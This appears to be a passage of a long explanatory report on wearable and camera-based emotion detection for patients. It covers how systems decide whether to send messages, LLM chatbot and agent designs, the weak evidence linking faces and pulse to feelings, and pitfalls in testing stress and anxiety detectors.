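Neural networks can work without hand-designed features. Al Ghoul fed one-minute stretches of the cleaned pulse wave into a network whose small filters slide along the wave and learn which shapes go with which label. He compared twelve designs, always testing on people whose data had not been used in training. The more elaborate designs mostly did no better than the plain one, probably because recordings from only 28 people gave them too little data to learn from.

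### Deciding whether to send anything

The simplest decision stage is a fixed threshold. For example, the system might send Martin a breathing exercise if the probability of stress is above 70%, he is sitting still and he has had no message in the past two hours. A nurse can read that rule, question it and change it. Lowering the threshold catches more frights but also causes more needless interruptions. The rule treats every patient alike, and it keeps sending Martin breathing exercises even if he has ignored all the previous ones.

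A *contextual bandit* learns from the results of its earlier choices. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. It is like a gambler facing several machines whose unknown odds depend on the situation. The gambler should mostly play the machine that has paid best in similar situations, but occasionally try the others in case early bad luck made a good machine look poor.

For Martin, the machines are possible messages and the payout is a glucose test within two hours. Suppose that on mornings when he is worried and at home, the programme has sent a breathing exercise four times and he tested after one of them, an average of 0.25. It has also sent an explanation of what the after-lunch test is for four times, and he tested after two, an average of 0.50. Today it picks the explanation, and he tests, which counts as 1. The update moves the old average part of the way towards the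 new result:

new average = 0.50 + (1 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.60

The 5 is the number of times the programme has now tried that message. If Martin had not tested, the result would have counted as 0 and the average would have fallen to 0.40. The scores of the other messages stay the same, because nobody knows how he would have responded to a breathing exercise today.

This approach is attractive but needs a lot of data. Two messages a day for a month gives 60 tries. Spread over three possible messages and four kinds of situation, that is five tries for each combination, which is hardly enough to tell whether a message works or just got lucky. Designers often pool results from many patients to get more data, but the choice of message is then less personal. A bandit also ignores later effects. If a nagging message gets Martin to do a test today but makes him mute the app next week, the score records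 only the test.

It matters more who decides what the programme counts as success. If it counted a slower pulse ten minutes later as success, it would soon settle on breathing exercises, and Martin might end up calmer but still not testing.

### Letting a language model choose the reply

A language model can combine the patient's words with a pulse trend and a diagnosis before it writes the reply. The designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

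Shimgekar and colleagues give the language model fairly little freedom. Their ring supplies about 160 measurements a day, which software condenses into the plain sentences about change described above. The language model then adds a cautious paragraph on what the changes might mean. When a user asks for advice, the chatbot must recommend one skill from a closed list of 48, taken from dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking therapy that teaches concrete ways of coping. If the user's account and the ring's data disagree, the chatbot's instructions give priority to the user's account.

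The ring data changed the chatbot's replies. Over four weeks, 14.5% of the skills it suggested to the 30 people with rings were about the body, compared with 5.7% for the 30 people whose chatbot remembered only past conversations. Stress did not fall significantly more in the ring group. The groups may have differed from the start, because people chose their group partly by answering one of two flyers, one of which advertised the ring.

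*Towards an Empathetic and Meta-Cognitive Digital Therapy Framework* describes an early design that divides the work among three components. A planner learns by trial and error whether to probe, reflect or reframe, a language model writes a reply that follows that choice, and a separate critic accepts the reply, requests a new one or escalates. This division would let a therapist check the planner's choices without reading every sentence.

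The University of Ottawa's UbiMyTherapist, which Al Ghoul designed, gives the language model a larger role. In the full design, a smartwatch estimates the user's emotions throughout the day, and the system can offer an exercise without being asked. It plays a short breathing exercise through the earbuds if the user is driving, or a guided meditation if they are at home. The prototype that people tried, however, works by text and replies only when someone writes to it.

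Suppose a user writes that they have lost a friend and feel low. A coordinating program fetches the user's background, such as diagnoses and medicines, and a summary of the past week's emotion estimates. It also searches a textbook of cognitive behavioural therapy for the ten passages closest in meaning to the message and keeps the best two. The program puts all of this into one prompt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, writes the reply. Looking up information first is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, and it is meant to keep the model from inventing advice.

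Al Ghoul asked 24 volunteers to play one of three fictional patients and chat with four versions of the system. They rated how much each conversation resembled therapy, from 1 to 5. Plain GPT-4o averaged 1.25. Instructions to behave like a therapist raised the average to 3.38, adding the textbook raised it to 3.92, and adding the patient's background and emotion record raised it to 4.50. Al Ghoul concludes in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

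The experiment cannot show that real-time emotion data improved the system, because Al Ghoul simulated each patient's emotion record to fit the story. The records therefore contained no sensor error. The final version also added medical background and emotions together, so either could account for the improvement. Only that version asked for a username, which may have revealed to volunteers that it was the personalized one. Five therapists and counsellors rated a sample of the transcripts, giving the full system 4.02 and the instructions-only version 3.82. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model how to behave, which doesn't require data from a watch.

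### What arrives on the phone

Whatever does the choosing, the options are much the same. The table shows what each might look like for Martin.

| Reply | When it fits | What Martin gets |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercise | His body is tense and there is nothing he needs to do right now | "Breathe out slowly for a count of six. Do it five times." |
| Easier goal | He is tired or low and the day's plan is too much | "Leave the walk today. Just do the after-lunch test." |
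| Encouragement | He is doing the work and doubts that it helps | "Three after-lunch tests this week. Last week it was one." |
| Motivational interviewing | He is in two minds about doing it at all | "What would you do differently if you knew the after-lunch number?" |
| Silence | The reading is doubtful, he is busy, or his worry is already getting him to act | Nothing |
| Call to a clinician | He reports chest pain, talks of harming himself or has a dangerous glucose reading | His nurse rings him |

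A stress score from the wrist can trigger the breathing exercise but little else. For every other row, the system needs information about what Martin is doing, what he has managed this week or what he thinks about it, and it has to get most of that by asking him or reading his meter.

Deciding when not to send a message deserves more attention than it usually gets. Shimgekar and colleagues cite *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), in which a wearable triggered chatbots whenever it registered stress, though only a fraction of those events called for intervention. If a system responds to every event, its user will learn to swipe the messages away.

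Designers rely least on subtle inference in the part of the system that calls for help. Shimgekar and colleagues' chatbot switches to crisis guidance if someone mentions self-harm. Wristbands can also raise an alarm, but for events with much clearer physical signs than worry. IEEE EMBS reports that in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Empatica wristband that detects the movement and bodily signs of major epileptic seizures and alerts a caregiver.

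### An agent that can hold back

*Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a system built around the decision of whether to act. In its example, a software engineer's wrist sensor registers rising stress while she is absorbed in writing code. A breathing reminder would fit the reading but break her concentration. The system adjusts the light, temperature and sound of a room instead of sending health advice, but it has to make the same decision as Martin's programme.

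Every five minutes, software on the device summarises the wearer's signals and rates how reliable they are. Three small classifiers then estimate stress, mental workload and whether the wearer is too hot or cold. The system uses these estimates as evidence and does not act on them directly. Its short-term memory holds the last five actions it tried and how the wearer's body responded. Its long-term memory holds general patterns, such as that cooling the room helps when the wearer is working hard. For the first two days, the system relies on what suits people in general. It treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback over at least five days.

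A language model small enough to run without the internet then processes all this information in two passes. The first pass sets out what the signals suggest, how good they are, what has been tried before and whether the moment is suitable. The second checks the proposed action against the history and the context. The model must output a decision to intervene, wait or abstain. Ordinary software then checks that any action stays within safe limits and forces the system to abstain when the model's confidence is too low.

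The team tested this at 1,600 decision points and compared two small models with a fixed set of rules. The models chose the right action 78% and 81% of the time, against 48% for the rules. Removing the memory lowered one model's accuracy by about five percentage points, and removing the second pass lowered it by about seven. Removing the memory had a larger effect on choosing between light, heat and sound, where accuracy fell from 86% to 61%.

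No real people took part, though. A simulator generated the wearers and defined the right answers, and the models had trained on other scenarios from the same simulator. The fixed rules had no such training, so part of the gap comes from the models' familiarity with the simulator. The results still show that a very small model can follow a complicated decision procedure, and that keeping a memory of one user helps it do so.

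Two of the weaknesses would matter for patients. The models took 54 and 83 seconds to reach a decision on a small computer, a considerable part of a five-minute episode of fear. Their confidence scores also matched their actual accuracy less closely than the fixed rules' scores did, with an average error of 0.26 to 0.30 against 0.10. This undermines the safeguard of holding back when confidence is low, which works only if the scores reflect actual accuracy.

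### Reading fear in the way someone moves

Systems for chronic pain rehabilitation follow the same steps with quite different sensors. Olugbade and colleagues, in *How can affect be detected and represented in technological support*, object that designers tend to choose the most advanced affective computing methods, which for pain has often meant reading facial expressions. This suits a patient sitting opposite a doctor better than someone hanging out washing. They examined whether body movement could reveal the three feelings that most affect people with chronic pain: the pain itself, fear or anxiety, and low mood.

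A woman with long-standing back pain might wear small motion sensors on her trunk and legs and electrodes on the skin of her lower back. When she bends to pick up a laundry basket, the sensors record the angle and speed of each body part, and the electrodes record how hard her muscles are working. Features computed from these recordings describe how far and how fast she bends, whether she stops partway, whether she twists to spare one side, and whether her back muscles stay tense at the bottom of the bend, where most people's relax.

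To label the data, researchers need to know what the patient felt. The Health Research Authority's *Study of Everyday Physical Activities of People with Chronic Pain* describes recording patients, healthy people and clinicians during movements such as standing up from a chair, and collecting their confidence and anxiety through interviews, questionnaires and diaries. Observers can also rate videos for *guarding*, the stiff, hesitant movement of someone protecting a sore part. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at home, so the European project EnTimeMent has collected movement data and self-reports from people with chronic pain in their homes, while they do chores that matter to them.

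Some evidence suggests that fear itself affects movement. In *Kinematic analysis of movement impaired by generalization of fear of movement-related pain*, workers with low back pain straightened up more slowly than others while lifting an object, and this impairment was associated with their fear of movement, not with how much it hurt. But this result is for one movement in one group. *Sensing behavior change in chronic pain*, a review of sensor studies, found that many reported weak links between sensor data and what patients felt, including between muscle activity and fear of movement. The self-reports often covered a different period from the sensor data, which would make any real link look weaker.

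The system's response should depend on which feeling it has detected. Physiotherapists who see that a patient is anxious can direct her attention to her breathing. If the woman with the basket is afraid, she might benefit from a smaller bend, a slow breath and encouragement, then a slightly deeper bend the next day. If the movement really hurts, she may need to put the basket on a table or stop for the day. A system that confuses fear with pain will either encourage her to continue through pain or advise her to avoid a movement she only fears, and she would have to notice the mistake herself.

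## Can a bodily signal, a face or a voice stand for a feeling?

At seven in the morning Martin's watch records a pulse of 93 and a little sweat, and a detector turns these into "probably stressed". Getting from the pulse to the feeling takes three premises:

1. Fear usually produces a certain pattern in the body, face or voice.
2. Other states rarely produce that pattern.
3. This is true of most people in most settings, including a man in his kitchen with a bad glucose reading.

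Psychologists call the first premise reliability and the second specificity. Fever is a reliable sign of measles, because almost everyone with measles has one, but it is not a specific sign, because very few people with a fever have measles. A detector infers the feeling from the signal, so it needs specificity at least as much as reliability, but researchers have mostly tested reliability.

### Does each feeling have a typical pattern?

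Faces indicate feelings only weakly. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on Ekman's six basic emotions. The largest analysis it reports, by Duran and Fernández-Dols, pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional events, with rates for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. In the review, a rate under 20% counts as no support, and strong support starts at 70%. People sometimes scowl when they are angry, but a camera that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

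Happy people may not show the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, even though it is supposed to be hard to fake. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

People match the textbook faces much more closely when they pose them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posed faces may show what people believe an angry or frightened person looks like. This is a problem for software trained on actors' faces, and probably for software trained on their voices.

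Bodily signals do a little better. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 adults from non-clinical samples. The experimenters induced an emotion, for example with a film or an imagined scene, and measured how the body changed from rest. The table gives some of the average changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

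| Measure | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | +0.52 | no clear change | +0.49 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| Quick skin responses | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.61 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Breathing rate | +1.47 | too few studies | +0.91 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Heart rate variability | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

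So emotions do change the body on average, but the results for anger and fear differed widely from study to study. The true averages are probably smaller, because journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. The bottom row is a problem for the many stress detectors that depend on HRV, but it rests on only four to nine samples per emotion, and HRV does tend to fall under laboratory stress.

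### Would another feeling produce the same pattern?

The skin responds about as strongly to happiness as to anger, and Siegel and colleagues found no bodily change that belonged to one emotion alone. Because a combination of changes might still be distinctive, they also trained a classifier on all the measures together to identify one of five emotions or a neutral state. It was right in 31.5% of cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six equally common categories. Bodily measures therefore carry some information about which emotion a person is having, but far too little to tell a frightened patient from a delighted one.

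Nobody really knows whether a face can stand for a feeling. Most studies report how often frightened people make the expected face, but not how often people make it when they are not frightened. In an invented example, a camera checks Martin's face at 1,000 moments, and he is afraid at 100 of them. If he makes the expected face at 22% of those 100 moments, the camera detects his fear 22 times. If he also makes it at 5% of the other 900 moments, because he is surprised, concentrating or squinting at the meter, the camera raises 45 false alarms. About two-thirds of its alarms are false, and it misses 78 of the 100 moments when he is afraid.

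The few existing checks are discouraging. Barrett and colleagues reproduce results from a study of which emotion words people in the United Kingdom and China associate with which facial movements. People in both countries linked "anxious" to a face with lowered brows, pressed lips and closed eyes. People in the United Kingdom also linked that face to "sad", "depressed" and "embarrassed", which are very different states for a health programme to find in a patient.

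### Does the pattern hold across people and settings?

Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as anger or a threat, whereas Ekman's tradition treats it as fear. Those studies asked people to interpret faces and did not measure how people's own faces move during emotions. Barrett and colleagues looked for studies measuring these movements in small, remote societies and found none.

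Bodily patterns that distinguish emotions in one laboratory may not do so even in another laboratory. Two research teams used the same music and film clips to induce emotions, and each found a combination of bodily measures that told the emotions apart, but the two combinations did not match.

Siegel and colleagues think we should expect this. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or smile, and each of these makes different demands on the heart and lungs. In their view, "anger" groups episodes that people treat as alike, even though the body may respond differently in each. They compare an average bodily pattern for anger to the average American family of 3.13 people, a size no actual family has.

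### What defenders of basic emotions reply

Lisa Feldman Barrett co-wrote both reviews, and her own theory of emotion predicts what they found, so the replies deserve a careful hearing.

One possible explanation for inconsistent signals is that each emotion has its own pattern but something covers it up. *Basic emotion theory*, the view that a few emotions are innate and each has its own signature, allows for people hiding their feelings, calming themselves down or following local rules about what to show. *When You're Smiling* sets out this position, in which every emotion has a core face and the variation around it comes from non-emotional processes. On this view, a signature can still identify an emotion despite the variation.

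Another reply, from the psychologist Robert Levenson, is that emotions produced in the laboratory are too weak. Seeing a photograph of a snake is not much like meeting one, and the bodily signature may appear only when the feeling is strong. This is a fair point, but it is hard to test because ethics committees rightly limit how much fear researchers may cause.

Defenders can also cite a review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig, referenced in *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, which found that anger tends to change the body in a consistent direction, raising the pulse and lowering HRV. Siegel's average for HRV in anger is also a decrease, but it is small enough to be due to chance. A consistent direction would support reliability but not specificity, since fear also speeds up the pulse.

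*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can evolve without a distinctive facial expression, as envy and regret seem to have done. In this account, whether an emotion has one depends on whether showing it to others benefited our ancestors. This may well save the theory of basic emotions, but a camera can't use the face to detect an emotion that has no distinctive expression.

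Other researchers think the problem is that tests allow only six emotions. If faces express twenty or more feelings, such a test will make consistent expressions look inconsistent. Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues asked students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to pose 22 emotions. On Barrett's reading, the students shared moderately to strongly similar ideas of what anger, fear and surprise look like, with weaker agreement on disgust and sadness. But the students were only posing emotions, whereas *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* gave actors detailed scenarios to perform, covering 13 categories. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific faces. Other people's judgements of the photographs also changed once they had read the scenario. More categories may describe faces better, but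 the observer still needs to know the situation.

Patient care doesn't require settling much of this dispute. Even if the defenders are right that Martin's fear has a true signature, which he conceals by habitually keeping a straight face, his watch and his phone's camera still record only the concealed version. A detector can't use a pattern that is missing from the data, whatever the reason.

### Three months with a watch

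Most detectors for patients are designed to detect something coarser, such as stress, rather than to distinguish fear from anger. One way to test them is to compare a watch's stress score with the stress its wearer reports. In 2025, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of this kind, *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*.

Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and received four short surveys a day on their phones. They rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. The watch calculated a stress score from heart rate, HRV and movement, and a "body battery" score for energy, both from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each survey and tested whether a student's score was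 higher than usual when that student felt worse than usual. The number of students with enough data differed by measure, and was 781 for tiredness.

| What the student rated | What the watch gave | Students | Change in the watch's figure for each extra point | Strength of the link (0 = none, 1 = in step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slept well | Hours asleep | 709 | 20 minutes more | 0.26 |
| Tired now | Body battery | 781 | 1.55 points lower | 0.08 |
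| Stressed now | Stress score | 730 | 0.49 points higher | 0.03 |

The link was strongest for sleep, though still modest, partly because sleeping long is not the same as sleeping well. For stress there was almost no link. Going from "not at all" to "very much" stressed was associated with a rise of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, while the score rose by about 23 points between the morning and evening surveys regardless of what the student felt. For a substantial share of the students, the score was lower when they felt more stressed.

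The team tried 15 ways of lining up the watch's stress readings with the surveys, using windows from 15 minutes to four hours placed before, around or after each survey. The link stayed tiny in all of them, so poor timing doesn't explain it. Missing data and low stress levels are more plausible explanations. The typical student was missing 42% of the stress readings, partly because the watch gives no score during exercise. The students were also rarely very stressed, averaging 2.4 out of 7, which left less to detect. The study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression.

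Garmin does not publish its stress score formula in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. About 57% of all scores fell between 0 and 25, the range the company labels as rest, with a sharp break at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may have chosen this cut-off to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed.

The problem also appears among office workers, and when heart rate variability (HRV) is used directly instead of through Garmin's formula. *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress* (Martinez, Grover and colleagues, 2022) reports 14,695 answers about stress from 657 office workers over eight weeks. HRV explained about 1% of the variation in reported stress on average, and 2.2% at best. About a year later, 327 of the same people reported when the most stressful part of each day had been, and the researchers calculated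 HRV for exactly that period. It explained 2.2% of the variation, less than the 3.2% explained by HRV over the whole working day. HRV was related to stress, but knowing it would hardly help someone guess how stressed a person felt.

### Stressed, or just excited?

*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which 60 people wore a Garmin watch and a chest strap while resting and doing stressful mental tasks. The watch's stress score was clearly different during the tasks than at rest, and it agreed with the chest strap's measures of heart rate and HRV. But it barely predicted how stressed people felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better. The watch seems to measure the body's state reasonably well, but the weak step is inferring the feeling from that state.

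In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 28 days and reported their moods five times a day. Higher stress scores went with positive moods of high or moderate intensity, and lower scores went with feeling calm or relaxed. The score had no link to negative moods. The researchers conclude that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleading. Their sample was small, young and mostly female, but the result is what Russell's map would predict for a device that measures arousal and not valence. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, Eiko Fried, one of Siepe's co-authors, likewise explains that a faster heartbeat could mean that someone is afraid, excited or sexually aroused.

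*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes research in which skin conductance and pupil size follow arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity follow pleasantness. A device that measures both kinds of signal could in principle estimate both arousal and pleasantness. However, Siegel's averages cast doubt on heart rate as a sign of pleasantness, since heart rate rises in both anger and happiness.

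### Is asking any better?

All of these comparisons assume that the person's answer is true, which is open to challenge. People forget, make their answers more presentable, or tap the middle option to finish the survey quickly. Some have *alexithymia*, a difficulty in putting feelings into words. Martin might tap "neutral" on a morning when he is frightened. If the answers are inaccurate, an accurate watch would appear to perform badly.

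Bad answers probably aren't the main explanation. The same students in Siepe's study answered all three questions, and the watch's readings matched their answers about sleep roughly ten times as well as their answers about stress. In Martinez's study, people's ratings of stress and anxiety also tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.64. Each person gave both ratings within the same minute, which weakens this evidence, but random tapping would be unlikely to produce that correlation.

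The watch and the wearer may also both be right, but about different things. "Stress" can mean a bodily reaction or an experience, and Siepe and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between the two. They cite a study with the same model of watch in which heart rate and stress scores rose after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch had detected a real bodily change, but not one its wearers would have called stress.

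A person can also feel distressed without much change in their pulse. Martinez and colleagues point out that the body reacts to a threat through two systems. One works through the nerves and speeds up the heart within seconds. The other releases the hormone cortisol and can stay active for up to 90 minutes after the cause has gone. Lasting strain, such as caring for a relative with dementia, may keep cortisol high without much effect on the pulse. A patient who has worried about an illness for months could therefore feel dreadful while a wrist sensor gives a normal reading.

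Which measure to trust therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find out whether worry is about to make Martin skip a test, the worry he feels is what matters, and he is the best, though imperfect, source on that. If the aim is to follow strain on his heart, his pulse may matter more than his opinion. Siepe and colleagues also note that a signal that disagrees with self-report might still help predict later health, because it adds information the questionnaire lacks. That is a reason to collect both, but it does not justify displaying "stressed" on the screen.

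### Why patients are a harder case

Nearly all of this evidence comes from healthy people. Siegel pooled non-clinical samples, Siepe's students were 22 on average, and Martinez studied people at work. Patients have illnesses and take medicines that affect the organs the sensors measure, and sometimes the face and voice.

Beta blockers lower the resting pulse and also blunt its rise during a fright. Resetting the watch's baseline corrects for the lower resting pulse, but the peak it has to detect is still smaller.

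Atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, makes the gaps between beats irregular all the time. A patient with intervals of 620, 900, 710, 1,040 and 680 milliseconds has an unremarkable average pulse of 76, but an RMSSD, the measure of unevenness worked out earlier for Martin, of about 297 milliseconds, compared with 23 when Martin was calm. A detector that treats high variability as relaxation would rate this patient as extremely relaxed, even during a panic. Software that discards intervals too different from their neighbours will throw away most of the recording.

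Long-standing diabetes can instead hide fear from a sensor. High glucose damages the nerves that control the heart and sweat glands, which flattens heart rate variability (HRV) and can reduce sweating. Without a personal baseline, a system would classify such a patient as stressed all day. With one, it would treat the low HRV as normal, but HRV would have little room to fall when something frightened the patient. Martin, who has had diabetes for twenty years, could easily be in this position.

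Some symptoms look just like fear. Low blood sugar, a risk for anyone who takes insulin, causes sweating, trembling and a pounding heart, and the patient needs sugar. Pain can also speed up the pulse and make the skin sweat, and fever and breathlessness raise the heart rate even without emotion. A face in pain often has lowered brows and closed eyes, much like the face that people in the United Kingdom and China linked to anxiety and sadness.

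Parkinson's disease stiffens the muscles of the face, so a person who is amused or frightened may show very little. The voice often becomes soft and flat as well. Strangers can mistake this for sadness or lack of interest, and a model trained on healthy actors would probably make the same mistake. A stroke that weakens one side of the face causes a similar problem, and so can some medicines for psychosis, which may reduce facial movement.

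Culture adds to the difficulty, because patients have learned different rules about what to show. Quickly raising the eyebrows is a friendly greeting in much of Europe, a general "yes" in Samoa and impolite between adults in Japan. A patient who keeps a composed face out of respect for the doctor may be as worried as one who cries. A nurse who is unsure can ask, and can take into account that the patient has Parkinson's or started a new tablet last week. Software can do some of this if it has access to the medical record and can ask patients how they feel.

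## How accurately can anxiety and stress be detected in daily life?

In recent tests in daily life, on people whose data the software had not trained on, wearables detected anxiety only slightly better than guessing. Earlier results were higher. *Wearable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Anxiety* (Abd-alrazaq, AlSaad and colleagues, 2023) pooled 17 studies and found an average accuracy of 82%. In the ten studies that reported more detail, the detectors identified 79% of anxious cases and correctly ruled out 92% of the others. Most of the difference comes from how researchers test a detector, and the tests with the lower scores are closer to what would happen on Martin's wrist.

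There were already reasons to doubt the 82% in 2023. Individual results ranged from 50% to 100%. When a study had tried several versions of an algorithm, the reviewers kept the highest result, so the pooled figure is an average of the best results. Two-thirds of the 21 studies in the review had 100 participants or fewer. Some studies tried to detect anxious feelings and others tried to identify people with an anxiety disorder, which is a different task. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for clinical use.

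Accuracy can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. In 14 of the 18 studies that reported group sizes, people without anxiety outnumbered those with it. If 80 out of 100 people are calm, a program that labels everyone calm is 80% accurate but never detects anxiety. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the percentages of anxious and calm people correctly identified. This program identifies 0% of the anxious people and 100% of the calm ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

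### What pushes the scores up

Stress is easier to recognise in a laboratory, where recordings are often labelled by task, such as the speeches and mental arithmetic in WESAD. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) point out in *Take it Personally* that models trained on such data often learn to recognise the task instead of the person's experience of it. Someone standing up to give a speech has a different pulse from someone sitting quietly, even if they enjoy public speaking.

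A bigger problem is testing a model on people whose data it was trained on. Software usually cuts a recording into short, overlapping pieces. If it then shuffles the pieces and sets some aside for the test, a piece recorded at 7:01 in Martin's kitchen may be in the test data while the next piece, which shares half its heartbeats, is in the training data. The model can then get the answer right by matching the two. *Person-independent testing* prevents this by putting all of a person's data in either the training data or the test data.

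*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) gives an example of how much the testing method matters. Shahriar tested detectors on three public collections of wristband recordings in two ways. The first used a single split, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The second trained on everyone except one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each participant.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Best accuracy, 80/20 split | Average accuracy, one person left out |
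|---|---|---|
| Stress, aerobic exercise and anaerobic exercise | 96% | 71% |
| Students who did well and badly in an exam | 98% | 63% |
| A demanding mental task and rest | 99% | 50% |

Shahriar writes that no person's data was on both sides of the 80/20 split. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in the table, because both methods would then test on new people and should give similar results. A drop would be expected if parts of the same person's recording had ended up on both sides. The exam data would be especially vulnerable, since each of the ten students was either a high or a low scorer throughout, so a model could predict the score group by identifying the student.

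Even a test that holds out whole people can give the model information that a new watch would not have. For example, researchers can compute the scale that makes different people's skin readings comparable from other people's data, which is all a watch has on the first day. They can also compute it from the test person's entire recording, so that Martin's afternoon readings help classify his morning. Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) read the methods sections of 50 WESAD studies for *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, and only five stated whose data had set the scale.

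The choice of whose data sets the scale can decide whether a new technique looks worthwhile. Chai and colleagues first trained a neural network to spot faulty stretches in skin recordings. When the scale came from other people's data, this training raised the network's score on the WESAD dataset by 0.078 to 0.227, on a measure from 0 to 1. When the scale came from the wearer's whole recording, the gain was at most 0.050 and could have been due to chance. The pattern reversed on a second dataset of 26 people, so no fixed correction would work for the other 45 studies.

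### A test on fifty new people

*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a careful recent study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), analysed data from 245 adults with depression who wore an Apple Watch and used their own iPhones for 13 weeks. In three eight-day periods, an app asked them five times a day how anxious, stressed, sad or happy they felt at that moment, among other questions. They answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the researchers counted a feeling as present if the answer was anything above "not at all".

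For each questionnaire, the researchers took the sensor data from the preceding period, which they varied from 15 minutes to three hours. They turned it into 29 features, including heart rate, steps and surrounding noise, and in some versions added 11 features about the previous night's sleep. They trained the models on 195 people and tested them on the other 50, for whom the models had only the data the devices recorded.

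The researchers measured performance by AUROC. For anxiety, this is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random moment when someone reported feeling anxious than to a random moment when someone did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.545 for anxiety, 0.554 for stress, 0.573 for sadness and 0.586 for feeling energetic. The results for happiness and loneliness were no better than chance.

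The signal is real but very weak. With an AUROC of 0.545, the detector ranks the two moments correctly about 55 times in 100. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried ten combinations of time period and sleep data for each feeling and reported the one that did best on the test group. The two moments can also come from different people, so some of the detector's small advantage may come from telling anxious people apart from calm ones, which would not help it notice when Martin becomes anxious.

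Detection becomes much easier when researchers leave out the ambiguous cases. In the same data, the AUROC for sadness rose from 0.573 to 0.710 when Akre-Bhide and colleagues kept only the answers "not at all" and "extremely". A study that compares only the calmest and the most distressed moments will therefore report much better detection than one that includes the whole day, and most of Martin's day falls between those extremes.

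The detectors also worked better for some people than for others. They did better for men on seven of the nine feelings, including anxiety, although only about a third of the participants were men. They detected anxiety and stress better in people over about 30 than in younger people. In some groups, a few of the detectors for other feelings gave higher scores when people did not report the feeling than when they did.

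Nobody knows exactly why the models worked better for men. One of the most influential inputs was Apple's estimate of the energy a person uses at rest, which differs between men and women, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the wearer's sex. Since the average AUROC was 0.545 and the figure for men was higher, the figure for women must have been lower, and the detector may be useless for a young woman.

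All 50 test participants came from the same study as the training group and used the same kind of watch. A stricter test would be to try a finished detector on data that another team collected from other people. Few studies do this. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of people with diagnosed mental disorders, and only one had tested its model on outside data. The typical study had about 60 participants, and 19 of the 42 collected data for a week or less. One of the anxiety detectors in the review had an accuracy of 92%, but figures like this are hard to trust until someone has tested the detector on outside data.

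### A questionnaire does as well as the watch

A detector might do better with some information about the wearer. *WatchAnxiety* (Ahmed, French and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 72 University of Virginia students who had moderate to severe social anxiety. The students wore a Samsung smartwatch for about nine days and received up to seven phone prompts a day to rate how anxious they felt, from 1 to 10. Any rating above 1 counted as anxious.

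The team first trained a neural network on heart-rate data from hospital workers and then adapted it to the students. They combined its output with questionnaires the students had completed once, at the start, about lasting traits such as fear of being judged. The combined system had a balanced accuracy of 60.4% on students it had not been trained on.

The watch data contributed little to this result. The questionnaires alone gave a balanced accuracy of 60.16%. The heart-rate network alone detected 58.5% of anxious moments and correctly classified 36.7% of calm ones, for a balanced accuracy of 47.6%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

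A one-off questionnaire can score 60% because some people feel anxious much more often than others. It separates anxious students from calm ones but gives each student the same answer all day, every day, so it can't help choose when to send a message. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the heart-rate data make the system's answers vary over time, as they should. But of the students whose results they cite to show this, nine had a balanced accuracy below 50% and seven had one above it, so the variation did not reliably follow the students' anxiety.

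The researchers also applied their method to 10,095 daily answers from the hospital workers. Its balanced accuracy was 59.1%, almost eight percentage points higher than that of an earlier method that used all the data from the workers' fitness trackers. This result suggests that the method works about equally well in two quite different groups, but the combined system again includes questionnaires.

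### The hard-to-beat personal average

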